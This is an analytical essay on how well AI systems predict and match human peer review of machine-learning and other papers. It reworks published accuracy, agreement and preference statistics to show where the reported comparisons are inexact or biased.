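The best-known claim concerns the Automated Reviewer, part of The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in Nature. OpenAI's language model o4-mini reviews each paper five times under the official NeurIPS guidelines. It then acts as area chair, reads the five reviews and accepts or rejects the paper.

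Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with real ICLR decisions. The Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on papers from 2025, which are too recent for the model to have seen in training. They put human reviewers' balanced accuracy at 66%. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance".

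The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. In the table published by Beygelzimer and colleagues, excluding withdrawn papers, one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 accepted by both. They rejected 558 and 569, with 462 rejected by both. If the first committee's decisions are the reference labels, the second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first accepted and rejected 83% of those the first rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 65.4%. Reversing the roles gives 66.0%.

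The Automated Reviewer is therefore being compared with a whole committee, which is a better guide to the consensus than a single reviewer. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because the committees judged NeurIPS papers and the AI judged ICLR papers. They explain that ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference to publish all its decisions, while NeurIPS 2021 ran the only modern experiment with two committees.

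| | NeurIPS 2021 committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Accepted papers that the judge rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that the judge accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Share of papers the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |
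| F1 score for accepting every paper | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published results. They matter because Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat people on the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts with the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct. The score rises with the conference's acceptance rate, even if the judge is no better. A judge that accepted every ICLR paper would score 0.52 or 0.61, which is also higher than the human score of 0.49.

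Most of the Automated Reviewer's lead on F1 disappears after a correction for the two conferences' different acceptance rates. On a set of papers with the NeurIPS acceptance rate of 27%, it would score about 0.54 if it made errors at the same rates as on the older papers, and about 0.51 if it made them at the same rates as on the newer ones. The published lead is statistically significant (P < 0.001), but the test only rules out chance as an explanation and does not correct for the difference in acceptance rates.

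Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in balanced accuracy between the AI and people (P = 0.319 for the older papers and 0.921 for the newer ones). This does not show that the two are equal. With samples of this size, the difference has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the AI could be somewhat better or worse than a committee.

The committees and the Automated Reviewer also make different errors. The committees were strict, and each rejected half of the papers the other accepted. The Automated Reviewer was lenient. It accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the newer ones, so a conference that used its verdicts directly would have to accept far more papers than it does now.

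### The highest score a perfect judge could reach

The same NeurIPS table gives a rough ceiling for balanced accuracy. Suppose each committee scores every paper on a hidden scale and accepts those above a cutoff. If the scores are normally distributed, two committees with these acceptance rates would accept 99 of the same papers when their scores correlate at about 0.50. The scores of a judge that knew the consensus would then correlate with either committee's scores at √0.50, or about 0.71.

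If that judge accepted the same share of papers as the committees, it would accept about 62% of the papers that one committee accepted and reject 86% of the papers that committee rejected, for a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy gives the accepted quarter of papers as much weight as the rejected three-quarters, so a judge can raise its score by being more lenient. The perfect judge would reach 76% by accepting about 40% of the papers.

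These figures are close to the 75% implied by the NeurIPS simulation discussed earlier, but they are approximate, since an error of 0.1 in the correlation between committees would move them by about 3 points. The ceiling at ICLR is probably similar. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, calculated a reliability of 0.327 for a single ICLR 2025 review, just above the range of 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for NeurIPS.

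On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer therefore got about 60% of the way from guessing (50%) to the best possible score (76%), about the same fraction as the NeurIPS committees. If ICLR decisions are about as noisy as NeurIPS decisions, it predicted the consensus roughly as well as one committee's verdict would. That is an achievement for a small model from 2025, but better judgment could still remove about 10 points of error. The other 24 points come from noise in the decisions themselves.

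The committees were also at a slight disadvantage, because they were choosing papers to fill a conference, not to maximise balanced accuracy. If one committee had lowered its acceptance threshold to the level that best predicted the other's decisions, its balanced accuracy would have been between 67% and 68%.

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers written by The AI Scientist, and found that newer language models produced higher-scoring papers. But they had checked the reviewer only against decisions on human-written papers. A reviewer that partly rewards fluent writing could do well on that test and still overrate papers from newer models, which write more fluently. There are too few human judgments of the generated papers to tell whether this happened. The researchers submitted three of the papers to an ICLR workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance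 threshold, and concluded in their own review that none was good enough for the main conference.

### The Agentic Reviewer and a single human reviewer

Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, a free online service, gives authors feedback much faster than a conference would. According to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*, it searches for related work, reads the paper and scores it on seven qualities, such as originality and clarity. To combine these into one overall score, Jiang and Ng fitted a formula to the human ratings of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On 147 other submissions, the correlation between the AI's score and one human reviewer's was 0.42, and the correlation between two human reviewers' scores was 0.41. Jiang and Ng conclude that their system is approaching human-level performance.

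The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the AI and the human both try to predict one other person's score, but it sets a low standard. If the reviewers scored independently, a judge that knew the consensus would correlate with one reviewer at √0.41, or about 0.64. The AI's correlation with the consensus would be 0.42 / 0.64, or about 0.66, compared with 0.64 for a single reviewer. Conferences don't usually rely on a single reviewer, and the average score of four would correlate with the consensus at about 0.86.

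With only 147 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.41 is too small to be meaningful. The ceiling is also uncertain. It would be 0.57 using Huang and Zhou's reliability estimate of 0.327, which comes from 8,655 submissions to the same conference.

The ceiling also depends on whether the reviewers influenced each other. ICLR's final ratings are the ones that stand after the authors reply and the reviewers confer, as *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) explains for the 2026 conference. If Jiang and Ng used final ratings, discussion may have raised the human correlation. If it would have been 0.30 without discussion, a perfect outside judge could reach only 0.55, and the AI's 0.42 would correspond to a correlation of 0.77 with the consensus. The published figures are therefore consistent with an AI that is as good as one reviewer or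 clearly better.

Other AI reviewers have reached the level of a single person. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the human reviews. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, as the NIH panel study did. The human reviewers scored 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS, and GPT-5 scored 0.36 and 0.26. DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, scored only 0.14 and 0.12.

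Huang and Zhou found a much larger gap, but with weaker models that were given less text. When GPT-4o-mini rated all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts, its ratings correlated with the average human score at 0.204. A single human reviewer's scores correlated with the average of the other reviewers' scores at 0.445. Huang and Zhou's reliability figure implies that a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that same average at about 0.77, so the human reviewer was also far below the ceiling.

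### When the human score is too easy to beat

An AI can beat human reviewers on some measures even if it can't tell good papers from bad ones. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected. For each paper, they averaged the scores of all but one human reviewer, then measured how close the remaining reviewer's score and the AI's score each came to that average. Their measure of closeness is 1 for an exact match and falls by 0.1 for each tenth of the rating scale between a score and the average.

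Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the held-out human 0.835, so the AI's typical error was 28% smaller. This is not clear evidence that the AI reviewed better, because noise in a person's score adds to its distance from the other reviewers' average. Even a judge that gave every paper the same score would avoid adding that noise.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the reliability of one review, and measure variance in units where one reviewer's scores have a variance of 1. With three other reviewers, the squared errors are on average

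- held-out human: (1 − r) + (1 − r)/3
- same average score for every paper: r + (1 − r)/3
- consensus score for every paper: (1 − r)/3

With r at 0.29, these come to 0.95, 0.53 and 0.24. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so giving every paper the average score would produce an error about a quarter smaller than the human reviewer's. This method has a smaller error than a human reviewer whenever r is below one half, however many other reviewers there are. All the reliability estimates in the earlier sections from full ranges of papers and proposals are below one half, except those based on the 2014 NeurIPS variances, which were probably too high.

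The table adds the calculated results to the measured ones, assuming three other reviewers and normally distributed errors.

| Judge | Closeness to the other reviewers' average |
|---|---|
| Knows the consensus (calculated) | 0.918 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.882 |
| Gives every paper the average score (calculated) | 0.877 |
| Held-out human | 0.835 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.791 |

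By this measure, Claude was barely better than a judge that gives every paper the same score. The comparison slightly understates Claude's lead, because a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers varies more in quality than the full set of submissions. If that raised the reliability of one review to 0.4, the constant judge would score 0.857, and Claude's lead over it would be larger.

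Claude did more than stay near the average, as its scores partly distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, and got 0.71. Ties count as half, so a judge that gave every paper the same score would get 0.50. If ICLR decisions are as noisy as those of the 2021 NeurIPS committees, a judge that knew the consensus would get about 0.83.

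How closely a judge's scores match people's also depends on how strict the judge is. GPT-5.5 gave the papers an average of 3.6 out of 10 and Claude gave them 4.7, so some of GPT-5.5's larger error may come from its strictness. A simple adjustment could correct this without changing which papers it preferred. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) reports the opposite problem in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose ratings were 1.46 points too high on average. Its ratings differed from people's 1.31 times as much as people's differed from each other's, and the high average probably accounts for much of the difference.

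Good agreement with people does not rule out bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude review two versions of each paper, which another model had rewritten to sound more confident or more cautious while keeping the scientific content the same. Claude preferred the confident version of 40% of the papers and the cautious version of 6%. For 21% of the papers, it gave only the confident version a score high enough for acceptance. Human reviewers may also reward confidence, but the researchers did not test them on the rewritten papers, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude learned the bias from people.

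### When people help to make the decision they are predicting

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tests a panel of AI reviewers with different priorities, such as theory, experiments or clear writing. An AI author replies to their criticisms, and an AI area chair makes the decision. On a set of ICLR 2025 papers, the best version of the system matched the conference's accept or reject decision 81.8% of the time, below the 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

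However, those human reviewers had helped to make the decisions. A reviewer who liked a paper raised its average score and argued for it in the discussion, which made acceptance more likely. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as simply accepting the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, moving one random reviewer's rating by one level would reverse the decision on about 30% of the papers.

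To see the size of the advantage, suppose that four reviewers each have a reliability of 0.3 and the conference accepts the top half of papers by average score.

| Judge | Matches the decision |
|---|---|
| One of the four reviewers | 74% |
| A reviewer from a separate committee | 64% |
| An outside judge that knows the consensus | 79% |

Taking part in a decision raises a reviewer's rate of agreement with it by 10 percentage points. An AI that matched 72% of the decisions would therefore look slightly worse than human reviewers, even though it did 8 points better than a person without a vote. ReviewerToo's 2-point deficit could hide a similar advantage, but the experiment had no independent human reviewers to confirm this.

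The accuracy figures in *ReviewerToo* are also higher than they would be for ordinary submissions. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 of the conference's orals and spotlights but only 300 of its 3,115 accepted posters, so the highest-rated papers make up two-thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with 16% at the conference. These papers are easier for both people and AI to tell from rejected ones. The 81.8% figure is not comparable with the Automated Reviewer's results.

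The AI's result also wasn't very stable. The system scored 74.8% when the AI area chair read only the three best AI reviewers' reports, 61.2% with a slightly larger panel, and 81.8% only with the full panel. Sahu and colleagues report the best of several versions tested on the same papers, so some of that version's lead over the others may be luck.

Jiang and Ng ran into the same problem with the Agentic Reviewer. One human score predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the AI score. They warn that the comparison is unequal because the conference based its decision partly on that human score.

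This advantage also affects an August 2026 comparison of three companies' models. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with median ratings of 6 and 4 from both GPT and Claude, and 8 and 6 from Gemini.

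Human reviewers rated orals significantly higher than posters (a median of 6.5 versus 5.33), but none of the three models did. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez conclude that the models miss finer distinctions of quality. But the human ratings had influenced which papers became orals, and each rating was an average of several people's scores, while each model reviewed a paper only once. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on very few of the papers they chose for talks. If the choice of orals at ICLR is similarly unpredictable, even a judge that knew the consensus would have trouble telling orals from posters.

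### Tests on papers without a decision

A fairer test would compare an AI and a person on the same papers, score both against other reviewers who worked independently, and avoid papers the AI might have memorized. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) came close to this in November 2026. It used ICLR 2027 submissions that had received their first reviews but no decisions. For each paper, Guo set aside one human reviewer and compared both that person's rating and the AI's with the average rating of two other human reviewers.

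| AI reviewer | Papers | AI's correlation with two reviewers | One person's correlation with two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Across the 36,464 submissions with three reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20. This corresponds to a reliability of about 0.15, half the usual estimate for machine-learning conferences. The reviewers had not yet discussed the papers, which supports the suspicion that discussion inflates agreement in other data. But the conference also used a four-level rating scale, and more than half of the ratings were a 2, which leaves reviewers less room to agree on how to rank the papers.

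These human ratings are so noisy that even a judge that knew the consensus would have a correlation of only 0.51 to 0.55 with the average of two reviewers' ratings. Claude's correlation of 0.44 is therefore at least 80% of that ceiling. Taken at face value, this would make Claude as good a guide to the consensus as the average of eight or more reviewers. But the 95% interval for Claude's lead over a single reviewer is very wide, from −0.01 to 0.42, so Claude may be no better than one reviewer.

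Guo asked the models to rate each paper from 0 to 100, while people chose from four ratings. This may have given the models an advantage, but converting their answers to four levels barely changed their lead. Guo could use only papers with a public preprint, which had somewhat higher ratings than the rest.

Guo's results also give a reason to distrust tests on older papers. Given only the titles of decided ICLR 2026 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. A model that has memorized who wrote a paper may also have memorized whether the conference accepted it. The Automated Reviewer's drop from 69% to 66% on newer papers could be a sign of this, although the drop is within the margin of error.

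Ranking papers well is different from deciding which to accept. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart, ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the newer version rated far fewer of them favourably. On a random sample of 183 submissions, the share rated favourably was 52 percentage points lower with the newer version, and no paper gained a favourable rating. Asking both versions to accept about 30% of papers did not eliminate this difference.

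A developer who reports good balanced accuracy for one model therefore can't assume that the next version will have it too. The developer would need to reset the cutoff between acceptance and rejection using new human decisions. In Huang and Zhou's study, with a fixed cutoff of 6 out of 10, GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings identified only 0.5% of the papers that people had scored below the cutoff. When they moved the cutoff so that the model rejected the same share of papers as people did, its kappa with people rose from 0.004 to 0.112, which is still weak. Guo plans to test newer models against the ICLR 2027 decisions on December 16, 2026.

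### Eight AI reviewers and three people

Combining several AI reviewers should help if they make different errors. In a study submitted on December 3, 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tested this on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, using eight models from different companies, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), the eight models together agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

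That is about as many reviewers as a paper usually gets, so the result is a good one for AI. It is also much less than eight. If each of n models is as good as one person, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of c, then the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

people whose errors are independent. Eight models are worth 2.4 to 3 people if c is between about 0.24 and 0.33. Adding more models of the same kind would then help very little, because the value of the panel can never exceed 1/c, or about three to four people. If the individual models are better than one person, as Guo's results suggest, their errors must be even more alike.

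Shared errors would fit with *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which found that AI reviewers of ICLR papers agree with each other too much. But AI reviewers do not always agree. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models rated the same 150 papers, and the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of the models rated 80% to 99% of the papers worth accepting, while the other two did so for only 7% to 17%. Two models can share some errors and still each make many others, so a low correlation between them is not evidence that a panel will be accurate.

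When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not become more consistent with human ratings, Newsroom America reports. Discussion had a similar effect on the NIH panels. Developers who want the benefit of several AI reviewers should therefore collect the reviewers' scores separately and average them.

The eight models together also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. People miss a great deal too, since only about a third of one committee's claims in the 2021 NeurIPS reviews had a match in the other committee's reviews. An AI panel could therefore miss a third of people's criticisms and still be as thorough as another group of people. The two studies matched criticisms in different ways, though, so the figures don't show that the AI panel found more than a second human committee would have.

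Wei and colleagues also gave the reviews to nine AI decision-makers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they had the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had the human reviews. The conferences had used those same human reviews to make their decisions, so the human reviews had an advantage, as the human reviewers did in *ReviewerToo*. To find out which reviews are more useful, researchers would need to give the decision-makers human reviews from a second committee that had no part in the decision.

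## AI-written reviews preferred to experts' reviews

Besides testing whether an AI reviewer can predict a conference's decisions, researchers can show people two reviews of the same paper, one by an AI and one by an expert, and ask which is better. In October 2026, two Harvard researchers reported that an AI won this kind of comparison almost every time. Random disagreement between judges cannot produce such a one-sided result, but a bias that the judges share could. Even if people do prefer the AI's reviews, those reviews may not be more accurate or lead to better decisions.

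### The Harvard comparison

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares an AI with human reviewers working in good conditions. It uses every eligible paper submitted between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. The sample has 124 papers and 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two. The experts had to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, but did not have to decide whether it deserved publication. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

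Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the anonymised paper and the experts' instructions, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews, so that the judge and the AI reviewer came from different companies. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

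EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that Claude with web access won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict when the order of the reviews changed. Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that the editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair.

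Two sources describe several further checks: Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) and a Chinese press report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

| Comparison | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | GPT-5.5 | AI won 132 of 134 |
| All pairs, with the paper supplied | GPT-5.5 | AI won at least 132 of 134 |
| Reviews of similar length | GPT-5.5 | AI won all 44 |
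| Human reviews rewritten in an AI's style | GPT-5.5 | Humans won none of 134 |
| Closest pairs among the better human reviews | GPT-5.5 | Humans won none of 28 |
| Claude and GPT each reviewing and judging | Both models | AI won more than 90% of 416 |
| Ten pairs | Three former editors | AI chosen in 26 of 30 judgments |

GPT-5.5 also rated the reviews out of ten, giving the AI an average of 8.7 and the experts 6.0. The gap was widest for suggesting further sources (9.55 against 4.73). Web access mattered a great deal there, since Claude won only 62% of those comparisons without it. The next widest gap was for comments on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), because many experts did not mention them. That part of the AI's lead comes from covering more topics, which is useful only if the figures needed work.

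### Why unreliable judges can give a reliable average

Disagreement between people limits a judge's accuracy on single comparisons, but researchers can still measure an average preference. Suppose people would split 60 to 40 in favour of the AI review on every paper. One person's verdict on one pair would be weak evidence, but over 134 pairs the AI review would win about 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the overall preference would be clear.

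Noise also pulls a win rate towards 50%, as it does when people compare two chatbots. If the editors sometimes chose carelessly, the 87% win rate probably understates their preference for the AI reviews.

Other errors do not shrink as the number of pairs grows. If k judges all compare the same n pairs, the expected squared error of the average preference is roughly

b² + J/k + P/n + N/(kn)

Here b is the judges' shared bias, J is the variance between judges in how much they favour AI reviews, P is the variance between pairs, and N is the noise in single verdicts. GPT-5.5 judged 134 pairs, which makes the P and N terms small. But it is only one judge, so its own bias remains, along with any bias it shares with other AI models.

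For the editors, k is 3 and n is 10. According to 新智元, any two editors agreed on 80% of the pairs. If all three judged the same ten pairs, the only pattern that fits both that figure and the 26 choices is that they were unanimous for the AI on seven pairs, split two to one for the AI on two, and two to one for the human on one. In that case, a majority preferred the AI review for nine of the ten papers, which would happen about 2% of the time if editors had no preference.

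That is good evidence that these three editors preferred the AI reviews, but weaker evidence about editors in general. One editor chose the AI review every time, and the other two chose it in 16 of their 20 judgments. With only three editors, the lower end of a 95% interval for the average editor's preference would be between 50% and 60%.

新智元 also reports that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it decided, so the 87% is the share of those pairs (26 of 30) in which the editors chose the AI review too. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had learned to judge reviews as editors do, because a rule of always choosing the AI review would have agreed with them just as often.

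The editors' 80% agreement is also close to the 77% expected by chance if each editor chose the AI review 87% of the time. They strongly preferred the AI reviews on average but agreed very little about which papers were the exceptions.

### Whether AI judges favour AI reviews

King and Worthington tested whether GPT-5.5 was giving higher scores for an AI's writing style. They had Claude rewrite all the human reviews in its own style while keeping the arguments, and the human reviews' average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Style therefore explains little of the result. But GPT-5.5 may also give higher scores to reviews that make the kinds of points Claude favors, and this test could not detect that because the rewriting kept the human reviewers' points. Having Claude and GPT exchange roles does not rule this out, since both may favor the same points.

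The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. Its researchers had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and measured the reviews' similarity on a scale where 1 means that a program represents two texts identically. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AIs wrote them and 0.81 when people did. The measure responds to wording as well as substance, but the gap grew relative to the spread of scores when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions that the reviews listed.

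The AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at 0.15. Noise in the human scores probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the AI reviewers agreed only because they shared human reviewers' values, their correlation of 0.49 would imply a correlation of about 0.38 with a single human review of typical reliability. But with 60 papers, the 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.25, so this calculation is only suggestive.

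The AI judges of literature reviews discussed earlier also agreed with each other far more than with experts. The three editors' choices are therefore more informative than GPT-5.5's 134 verdicts, despite being far fewer.

### Whether the editors knew enough to judge

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects that the editors could not judge the reviews' scientific depth because they had not studied the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. EconoTimes confirms that they had not read the manuscripts. Someone who has not read a paper can see whether a review of it is clear, specific and thorough, but not whether its central complaint is mistaken or it misses the paper's main problem. If all three editors rewarded thoroughness because they could not judge these things, adding more editors would not have corrected the error.

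Erz (2026) reports several related criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Almost all the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, and a language model wrote the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. Erz still credits King and Worthington with a wide range of checks and agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

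The check in which GPT-5.5 read the full papers only partly answers Li's objection, because the judge was still an AI. Studies with better-informed or more numerous human judges have found mixed results. Li cites one by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. King and Worthington mention two others. In one, human reviewers of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from an AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

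### Incorrect claims in the reviews

King and Worthington also tested accuracy separately from preference. They split the reviews into claims about each paper and had a language model check the claims against the text, without showing it who had made them. The model marked a claim as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it, such as a complaint that the paper lacks robustness checks when one of its sections describes them.

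| | Experts | Claude, without web access |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that found a claim wrong | 152 of 956 (15.9%) | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The difference is far too large to be noise, and the checker seems to have been reliable. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. The other three had wrongly counted against Claude. The checker also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted in reviews by changing a few words.

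The experiment therefore provides good evidence that Claude misreported the papers' contents less often than the experts did, but much less evidence about whether Claude's criticisms were right. A reviewer who demands an unsuitable statistical method has made an error, but the paper may contain nothing that contradicts the demand. Claims the checker could not verify also counted toward the total but not as errors, so making many of them would lower a reviewer's error rate.

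The accuracy test also used different AI reviews from the main comparison. It checked claims in reviews that Claude wrote without web access, whereas GPT-5.5's 132 verdicts were on reviews that Claude wrote with web access. For the web-assisted reviews, the researchers checked the citations instead. All 651 references with a standard identifier existed, and in 99 of the 100 uses that could be assessed, the reference was relevant to the point being made.

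### Scientists' ratings of individual criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) is a Carnegie Mellon University study in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI systems. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers and spent 469 hours on the task.

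They first marked whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it had at least some significance, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewers for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
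| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 led the best human by about 12 points (95% interval: 3 to 20). The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

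To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of the criticisms.

| Question | Two scientists agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Raw agreement on correctness is high mostly because the scientists accepted most criticisms. The figures imply that they marked about 89% as correct, so a judge that approved every criticism would match one scientist more often than a second scientist would. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only a little over a third of the time.

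Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict is very common. AC1 for correctness is 0.82, which they describe as almost perfect agreement. That description could mislead anyone who wants to test an AI judge against these ratings, because a single verdict of "incorrect" is not dependable. The comparison between reviewers is much more dependable because it averages hundreds of ratings from 45 people.

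The human baselines are harder to interpret because the scientists chose the best and worst reviewers after rating their criticisms. A reviewer who received generous ratings by luck was more likely to be chosen as the best, so the best humans look somewhat better than they were and the worst look somewhat worse. The midpoint between their correctness figures is about 86%, level with GPT-5.2.

In other respects, the comparison favoured the AIs. The researchers told each AI to make at most five criticisms, while a human review contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer limited to five points can leave out the minor ones that would lower the average, though Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter standard for the AIs. The best humans' criticisms received top marks on all three questions 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were good,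 but an author would have received more good criticisms from the best human.

The AI criticisms also followed a set format, with quotations to support each claim. This probably helped them when they were judged on evidence, and it would have made them easy to recognise.

When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as equal to or better than the best human reviewer in 48.6% of cases, Claude in 32.1%, and Gemini in 30.3%. They rated each model as equal to or better than the worst human reviewer in a majority of cases.

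The AI reviews did far worse here than in the Harvard study, where they were almost always preferred. That may be because the models were older and their reviews competed with the best of up to three human reviews instead of just one, or because the judges knew the papers much better, as Li thought they should. Having the Carnegie Mellon scientists judge reviews by the newer Claude would help separate these explanations.

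The two studies' results on accuracy also conflict. In the Harvard study, Claude made about a third as many false claims as the experts, but in the Carnegie Mellon study it was less often correct than the best human. Different definitions of an error may explain part of this conflict. Kim and colleagues found that a limited grasp of a subfield's methods was one of the main causes of incorrect AI criticisms. Checking a review against the paper's text would usually miss such mistakes.

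AI reviewers also repeated each other's points. Two criticisms of the same paper by different AIs made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this difference is because the AI reviews were shorter and concentrated on the main problems. After adjusting for the number of criticisms per review, AIs overlapped about three times as much as people, instead of six times.

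Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is therefore more useful than adding several. About a quarter of the AIs' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. But three AIs together raised only 46% of the points the human reviewers made.

### Authors and reviewers at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI reviews on papers under consideration at AAAI-26, a large artificial-intelligence conference. All 22,977 papers sent for full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation. The researchers then invited authors and committee members to rate their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses.

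The AI reviews got better ratings on six of nine criteria. The table shows the largest differences in average agreement with each statement, and the three criteria on which they did worse.

| The review... | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| raised points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| suggested improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| suggested improvements to research design | +0.49 |
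| was thorough | +0.48 |
| contained wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| contained technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |

In written comments, respondents complained most often about the AI reviews' poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, and also about nitpicking and excessive length. The AI criticisms in the Carnegie Mellon study scored higher on significance, but that AI could make only five criticisms and had to choose the most important ones, while the AAAI system produced long reviews. Finding a significant flaw is also a different skill from judging how much a sound paper contributes.

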